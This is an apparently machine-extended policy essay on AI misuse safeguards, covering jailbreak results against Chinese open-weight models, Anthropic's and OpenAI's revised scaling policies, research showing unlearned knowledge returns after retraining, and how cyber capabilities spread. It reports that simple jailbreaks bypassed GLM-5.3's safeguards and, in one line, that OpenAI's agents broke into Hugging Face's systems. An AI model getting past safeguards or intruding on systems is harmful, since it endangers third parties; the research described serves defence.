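Government evaluations of Chinese models mostly test safeguards against misuse. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were far more vulnerable than the American ones to jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the safeguards, and to hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a model working for someone else.

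A year later, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and that it refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. But it may be more resistant to jailbreaking and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

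Z.ai took some precautions with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned of the model's hacking ability and held back the trained parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, the company also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Anthropic had likewise restricted Mythos to vetted organizations.

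Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which published the work, competes with Z.ai and had an interest in the result. But CAISI sells no models, and its findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 point in the same direction.

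These results support the claim that Chinese developers currently guard less well against misuse, but the leakage argument needs a broader claim. If the later danger is loss of control, the argument depends on how a company trains its models, whether it checks them for signs of the wrong aims, how closely it supervises the ones it uses internally, and whether it would hold one back. Jailbreak tests don't measure any of this. A company could have poor defenses against jailbreaks and still monitor its internal models closely, or the reverse.

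Even for misuse, resistance to jailbreaks is only a partial measure of risk. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreak prompts. The decision to publish the weights may therefore matter more than any difference in refusal rates.

In the earlier worked example, a careful developer could give up far more of its lead to a rival with a 12% risk of catastrophe than to one with a 25% risk. No test of misuse safeguards can distinguish these rivals, so the second fact the leakage argument depends on has much less support than the first.

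A rival's level of care may also change. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it too wants AI development to be safe. Carlsmith raises the concern that if democratic countries lose their lead, an authoritarian government could use AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance. This different route to catastrophe would remain possible even if Chinese developers were just as careful, so a follower's safety record is little help in judging how likely it is.

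### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Companies have begun to use the leakage argument to justify their own safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

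The February 2026 version dropped that general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

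Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. For instance, protection against the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

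Anthropic kept two commitments to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, its term for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them.

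A large lead and equally careful rivals are also the two situations in which the earlier formula favors restraint. Anthropic makes no firm promise for the remaining case, in which a rival is both close and careless, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in July 2026, says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic added the possibility of such a pause in April, in a round of changes it described as mostly clarifications.

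The commitments depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors, and the company acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell which case applies. It also has a commercial reason to believe its rivals are more careless than they are.

### Arguments over the change

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, argues that such policies were never meant to make responsible companies slow down when others would not. When METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, it warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones raced ahead. It suggested letting a company continue if the risk from its rivals was unacceptable and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, but the company would have to tell its employees, board and government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, because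 tests are unlikely to be that conclusive.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade other companies or governments to act. He thinks they would probably treat the pause as a false alarm while the evidence of danger remains ambiguous. He accepts that a unilateral pause could someday be the best way to warn others, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

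Critics worried about how the change would affect other companies' promises. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if competitors did not make similar commitments, but accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise.

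Anthropic's own account of its first policy partly supports the critics' concern. Within months of the policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. Rivals that copied Anthropic's precautions may also copy its retreat. But a framework or a filter is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, so this history does not show that rivals would have paused too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

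### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

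OpenAI's clause rests on a different argument from Anthropic's. Anthropic worries that a developer that pauses will lose its influence to a worse one. OpenAI's clause covers a case in which the worse system is already available. Safeguards on a second system may then prevent little additional harm, because a terrorist refused by one model can use the other.

The conditions make it harder to use the clause as an excuse, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. A requirement to remain more protective than a rival is also weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. And if several companies adopted similar clauses, each could cite the others' adjustments to justify its own, until all had weaker safeguards than any would have chosen alone.

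GLM-5.3, as Fasano and colleagues describe it, is the kind of release the clause is meant to address, but it would not justify removing the safeguards from a much stronger model. According to the ExploitBench figures that Z.ai reported, unrestricted access to Mythos 5 would give an attacker a considerably better tool than GLM-5.3, so safeguards on Mythos 5 would still prevent harm.

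## What misuse safeguards leave inside a model

Safeguards on a model such as Mythos 5 can prevent harm while leaving the model with a latent capability to cause it. Misuse is then blocked only as long as the safeguards hold. Whether the capability remains depends largely on where the safeguard acts.

### Four kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, developers reward a model for declining dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds, but the knowledge it would need to comply stays in its parameters.

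Filters on inputs and outputs leave all of a model's knowledge in place because they work outside it. A separate program reads what users write or what the model answers, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic, for example, worked with government experts on a classifier that looks for nuclear dangers in conversations with its models. The classifier flagged test prompts from employees who did not know it was running.

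Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. Another, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes such text and is designed to leave its activity on other text unchanged. In most tests, much of the unwanted knowledge has remained in the model after unlearning.

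In data filtering, the developer removes texts on the dangerous subject before training, so the model has little opportunity to learn about it.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Does the knowledge stay in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's behavior | Yes |
| Input and output filters | Outside the model | Yes |
| Unlearning | The finished model's parameters | Mostly, in tests so far |
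| Data filtering | The training data | Mostly not, if the filter catches nearly all the material |

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) write in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that refusal training and filters "leave the underlying capability intact," and that a little retraining can restore what unlearning suppressed.

Developers sometimes have good reason to leave a capability in a model. Biologists and security engineers need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can give these biologists and engineers access to the capability while refusing others. But this protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model.

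### Testing whether knowledge is hidden or gone

If a model does no better than guessing on a quiz about a subject it was supposed to unlearn, we can't tell from the score whether it has lost the knowledge or merely stopped showing it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with the same parameters, apart from random variation in training. In mathematical terms, let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the model's parameters and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer completely if the mutual information between *Y* and the parameters after unlearning is zero:

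*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They had a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that were as independent as possible, such as the birth years of invented people, so that learning some would not help the model guess the others. If the model correctly answered questions about the facts left out of retraining, the unlearning must not have removed them.

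They mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and tried three methods: a version of gradient ascent, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The measure was a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

Both accuracies were measured on the facts left out of the retraining. The recovery rate was above 88% in every test where the model had kept nearly all its other abilities.

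The 88% recovery rate is somewhat higher than the share of knowledge that survived, because the questions had four possible answers and a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right. If the original model scored 65%, for instance, it beat guessing by 40 points. A model with a recovery rate of 88% would then score about 57%, which beats guessing by 32 points, or about 80% of the original margin. In the same example, a model with no knowledge left would have a recovery rate of 38%. By either measure, the methods had hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

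Two checks support this interpretation. A model that had never seen the invented birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the retraining taught it little about the birth years left out. Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the information was hidden. They taught it birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Its score fell to 32%, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 92%.

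Even when the unlearning method RMU was applied so heavily that the model could only guess on unrelated questions, the model could still recover much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

A high recovery rate is good evidence that knowledge remains, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is gone, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. The test also needs separate facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost skills such as programming, which are much of what matters for cyberattacks. The results come from methods available in 2024 and a model far smaller than today's frontier models, which might store knowledge or respond to unlearning differently.

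Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removing information completely if it is hard enough to reach. They still prefer removal as a standard because researchers tend to overestimate how well information in a model is hidden.

### Recovery without any of the removed material

Knowledge can also return when the retraining data includes nothing from the set the model was supposed to unlearn. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn particular training images, after which accuracy on those images was about 50%. Judged by accuracy alone, unlearning had worked perfectly, because a classifier trained from scratch without those images also scored 50%. The other images had presumably taught it enough to recognize half of the ones it had never seen.

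The researchers then trained the classifiers further, using only images they were meant to retain. Accuracy on the unlearned images rose to nearly 100%. The classifier trained from scratch stayed at 50%, so training on the retained images could not explain the rise by itself. The other classifiers must have kept something from their original training even when they scored 50%. The same thing happened with many different unlearning methods.

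This experiment involved individual pictures, whereas a dangerous capability in a language model draws on many texts and on general skills. Frontier models also go through more stages of training than an image classifier, so the size of the effect may be very different. Siddiqui and colleagues could predict how well a method would resist recovery by comparing the model's parameters before and after unlearning, and they used this to design more resistant methods. Unlearning may still work, even though earlier methods failed.

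### Models that never learned the material

In that experiment, researchers needed the classifier trained from scratch to tell whether the retraining had uncovered old knowledge or taught something new. Deeb and Roger had pointed out that how quickly a model relearns a subject means little without a comparison to a model that never learned the subject, and that training such a language model is expensive.

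In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments), leaving the data unfiltered for one model and removing documents related to biological threats for the others.

EleutherAI's strict filter rejected any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Many were harmless. In a milder version, a small language model checked the documents rejected from the final stage of training and put back those it judged safe. According to the group's summary, *Deep Ignorance*, the list had about 6,000 terms and the filter went through more than 400 million documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

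O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a harmless proxy for actual weapons work. The original questions were a poor test of knowledge, because a model could get 46% right by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of general ability in the filtered models.

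For comparison, the researchers took the model trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles its internal activity when it processes harmful text. They also tried a variant with extra training against attacks. At first these methods did about as well as filtering, slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the second version.

The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to retraining as models with safeguards added after training. They resisted up to 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the model's parameters) on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. Earlier studies had usually found that safeguards added after training failed within a few hundred steps.

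Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, even though the articles had nothing to do with biological threats. It did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. Siddiqui and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image classifiers, and the resemblance makes it less likely that their result was peculiar to image models.

Retraining a filtered model on biological texts mostly teaches it something new, so the 10,000 steps indicate how much teaching it needs. A recovery rate, by contrast, measures hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the amount of retraining, about 0.06% of the tokens in the original training, is not large in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a short retraining could probably run a longer one, but the researchers expect good material to be harder to obtain than compute, since creating the WMDP questions and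 texts cost more than $200,000.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) are less reassured in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, where they treat the 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to restore the lost performance. They estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable texts. Filtering can thus leave much less latent capability than the other safeguards, but the model could still acquire the capability later.

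### What data filtering does not remove

Filtering can remove facts from a model but leave its ability to understand and apply them when someone supplies them. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with the help of another AI model. The filtered models answered poorly from memory but well when they could read the relevant abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstracts. But none of the combinations of safeguards held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

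The danger of a model being able to use supplied material depends on what the model adds to it. In a longer version of the paper from 2025, O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the dangerous material could read it without a model's help. That argument works well for a small model that mostly repeats what it reads. But a frontier model might compare many papers, fill gaps between them and explain them to a beginner, so its ability to use supplied material could be much more dangerous. The experiments did not measure this kind of help.

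The same property could be useful in a model that stays on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it serves trusted users, which would make the capability depend on access to the database.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behavior than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise technical facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests without any specialized knowledge. Removing texts about pathogens may therefore do a lot to prevent misuse without making a model any less likely to pursue the wrong aims.

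Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, propose filtering pretraining data to reduce misalignment, by removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage people, but they did not test this. Their experiments, at Anthropic, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the results were more modest than those of O'Brien and colleagues. Filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues did not test how the model would respond to retraining.

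### Knowledge that gets past the filter

A filter can fail because relevant knowledge is scattered through documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from short phrases in English documents. To keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, they compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within them. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models of this size know too little about those subjects for a useful test.

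On medical text, the largest model trained without medical documents performed only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents lowered that fraction to about one seven-thousandth. This more precise filter left far less medical knowledge in the model, and it did less damage to related knowledge such as general biology.

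Rathi and Radford also used RMU on an unfiltered model and measured how much medical text it then needed to catch up with the original. At 1.8 billion parameters, it needed only a thirteenth as much as the model trained without medical words and phrases, which is strong evidence that RMU left knowledge in place. It needed two thirds as much as the model trained without medical documents. This gap is small, probably in part because the document filter had let a good deal of medical text through.

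Developers of frontier models would have to label vast amounts of data and would inevitably make mistakes. Roland and colleagues examined what happens when half of the training data has no label. They built models with small removable modules and directed most of what a model learned about a sensitive subject into one of them, so that deleting the module would remove much of the knowledge. Without the relevant modules, these models performed on the sensitive subjects as well as a normal model that had completed 60% of its training. Models trained on filtered data performed as well as a normal model that had completed 85%, so filtering had removed little of the knowledge.

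A developer that uses such modules can remove them before releasing the model. The released version then contains less latent capability, but the developer still has the complete model, which it can keep for trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method, tested on small models by removing Spanish or the biology in Wikipedia. Like data filtering, this method is likely to be weak when someone supplies the missing material.

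### Larger models

Several studies from 2026 indicate that filtering training data removes more capability from larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues in models with up to 5 billion. Maiwald and colleagues found it in models trained on proteins instead of text, with up to 3 billion parameters. As their models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved almost as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in other proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. The gap widens because larger models learn more from specialized data.

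The evidence is less consistent on whether larger models are harder to teach the missing material. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens, although all their models had trained on the same number originally. Even so, restoring the largest model's performance cost less than $80 in computing. That figure excludes the work of finding and preparing suitable protein data, most of which is public.

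A filtered model can also catch up very quickly by some measures. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on data without medical documents. It then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance over 300 million tokens, but they tested whether their models could answer questions, not how well they predicted text. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how their authors write, before it learns many medical facts.

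Glarou and Jaggi then combined filtering with unlearning during the original training by applying gradient ascent, at regular intervals, to some of the medical documents they had removed. The resulting model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and lost little general ability. This advantage grew with the size of the model. Unlearning may therefore work better during training than after it. However, 2.1 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training data.

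*Fool's Gold* (2026) tested a safeguard that is added after training, using much larger open-weight models with up to 122 billion parameters. The safeguard is designed to make a model give wrong answers to hazardous requests after someone has stripped away its safety training, rather than to remove the model's hazardous knowledge. The models' scores on WMDP did not fall by more than random variation, so they could still recognize the right answers.

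Roland and colleagues caution that they have not checked whether the benefits of filtering keep growing at the size of frontier models. Some frontier developers filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how much dangerous knowledge the models lack and how much their safeguards hide.

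## How a capability held behind safeguards gets out later

A developer can keep a dangerous capability away from the public only while it controls every copy of the model and nobody else offers the same capability without safeguards. Either condition can fail, and a model can also become more dangerous without changing, as people find better ways to use it.

### Publication, theft, rivals and better tools

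Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can remove the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without its outside filters, much as someone who downloads published weights does. Theft is harder to notice than publication because a thief has good reason to keep quiet, so defenders may not learn that the capability has spread. Karnofsky's doubts about protecting models from state-backed attackers suggest that theft is a serious possibility.

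Safeguards on one company's model also don't stop another company from building an equally capable one. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, on April 7, 2026. About three weeks later, according to Digital Today, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 71.4% of AISI's hardest cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

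Better tools can make an existing model more capable. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the tasks that take human experts about 3.1 hours. When researchers reran the tasks it had failed and let it use up to 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours.

Further training can add still more capability. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes all of its gains over GLM-5.2 to training after pretraining, because both use the same base model. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of the ability to build cyberattacks, and its cyber abilities grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, although few could do it as well as Z.ai. A test on the day of release therefore gives only a lower bound on what people may eventually do with the weights.

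### Why a later release can be worse

A capability that gets out later may be cheaper to use, so more people could afford it. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, so the comparison makes it look like better value than it was. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking abilities much cheaper and easier to obtain.

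Businesses may also have built AI into more of their systems by then. An attacker who takes over a model that reads a company's email and runs its software gains whatever access the company gave the model. As more companies rely on the same model, a single technique can affect more of them, and it becomes harder to stop using the model quickly. This part of the argument is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured how much it adds to the danger.

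Observers may also mistake low misuse for low capability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. If people made the same number of attempts with each model, someone who counted only the successful ones would conclude that the danger had fallen.

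### The same models with their safeguards off

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what OpenAI lets the public do with them. They show how much more capable the newer model is without those safeguards.

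The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The network had separate areas for ordinary business, administration and research. A model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research area. AISI told the model its goal but gave it no other help.

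AISI had planted weaknesses in its earlier networks for models to find, but it planted none in this one. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
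|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The successful models did original security research along the way. They formed hypotheses, tested them experimentally, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

Several features made the test easier than an attack on a well-defended company. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. However, Zorz reports that AISI thinks the models could do better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide. The network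 was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real companies, so the test doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against businesses in general.

Even with these caveats, the capability results contrast sharply with the refusal figures. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's safeguards improved, while the underlying capability went from failure on every attempt to success on every attempt. Anyone who judged the two models by visible misuse could have missed the increase in capability.

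### How far open-weight models trail

How soon such a capability becomes available without safeguards depends partly on how long open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier. AISI calls this lag a "preparation time" for defenders. Researchers measure it by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates. One, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index of cyber ability.

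| Source | Models compared | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading open-weight models | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open-weight models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

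AISI's figures indicate that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Barry's later estimate does not show that it widened again, because the two groups use different tests. The gap varied by task even within AISI's evaluation, where GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short, specialized tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the comparison on simulated attacks weaker because it had fewer of them than short tasks.

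OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, people will be able to download one with similar cyber abilities in May or June 2027. That is an extrapolation, and AISI warned in mid-2026 that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

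Mythos Preview is a test of what defenders do with such a period. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare (quoted in Willison, 2026). It therefore gave the model only to selected partners, in a program called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

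Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Mythos Preview flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%.

That percentage makes progress look slower than it was, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic had probably missed some repairs. But serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some overworked maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The main limit on progress had changed from finding flaws to how fast people could check, report and repair them. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws toward repairing them and getting the repairs to users.

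In August, Anthropic began offering a successor, Mythos 5, through security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot instruct the model to build an attack. Anthropic had already released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards that block cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders. The company also announced a fund of $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

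By then the head start was nearly over. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights two weeks later, about 20 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Axios reports that only selected security partners could use the model during those two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this short delay with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organizations register to use their strongest models for building attacks.

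Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview depends on the test. In late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar capabilities had "now arrived," citing GLM-5.3. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes it as close rather than equal. On Barry's index, GLM-5.3 stood in August where the closed frontier had been six or seven months earlier, in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By that measure, defenders still had some time left.

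### The case that safeguards buy time

GLM-5.3 may have been more dangerous in August than an unrestricted Mythos Preview would have been in April, because it was cheap and businesses had adopted more AI by then. But that would not prove that Anthropic's safeguards displaced any risk, because Z.ai would presumably have published GLM-5.3 whatever Anthropic did. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, attackers would have had a powerful model for five extra months and would still have gained GLM-5.3 in August, or perhaps sooner, since rivals could have trained on the unrestricted model's answers.

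The safeguards displaced risk only if they left defences weaker in August than they would otherwise have been. This could happen if organizations put off repairs because they saw few attacks. If they instead used the time to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, the safeguards lowered the later hazard as well as the early one.

Some displacement can also be worth accepting. Suppose attackers with an unrestricted model add 0.002 a month to the hazard. Keeping such a model from them for five months removes 0.010. If complacency then raises the later hazard by 10%, it adds 0.0002 a month, and the added risk would take 50 months to cancel that reduction.

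Whether the hazard falls over time is a separate matter, and it depends on how fast defences improve compared with how fast the capability spreads. In a simple model, the hazard is proportional to the number of capable attackers multiplied by the number of flaws they can exploit. Suppose the number of attackers grows *m*-fold over *L* months, while repairs halve the number of flaws every *τ* months. The hazard then changes by a factor of

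*m* × 2^(−*L*/*τ*).

If the number of attackers doubles in five months, the hazard falls only if defenders halve the number of flaws in less time than that. If the number of attackers grows tenfold in the same period, defenders have to halve the number of flaws about every six weeks. New software brings new flaws, and stronger models find old ones that earlier models missed, so *τ* has to describe the net decline in flaws.

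Some of the evidence favors defenders. Companies repairing their own code can move much faster than open-source volunteers. Anthropic reports that in the first three weeks of one of its security products, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. A repair also keeps working against every later attacker, including one with a stronger model.

But a fix protects users only after they install it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave an AI model, GLM-5.3, security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions, for roughly $1,000 each. So if many new flaws are found quickly, attackers could have more published fixes to work from unless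 software makers also deliver updates faster.

Organizations differ in how well they can use extra time. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports on two simulated attacks by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose testers got into both organizations. The water facility quickly detected and contained the intrusion, while the government organization failed to act on its security alerts. Months of warning would probably help the water facility much more.

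Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos, a critic, replied that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. In August, Anthropic offered suggested repairs without giving direct access to the model. This meets part of Z.ai's objection, though Anthropic still decides who can use the full model.

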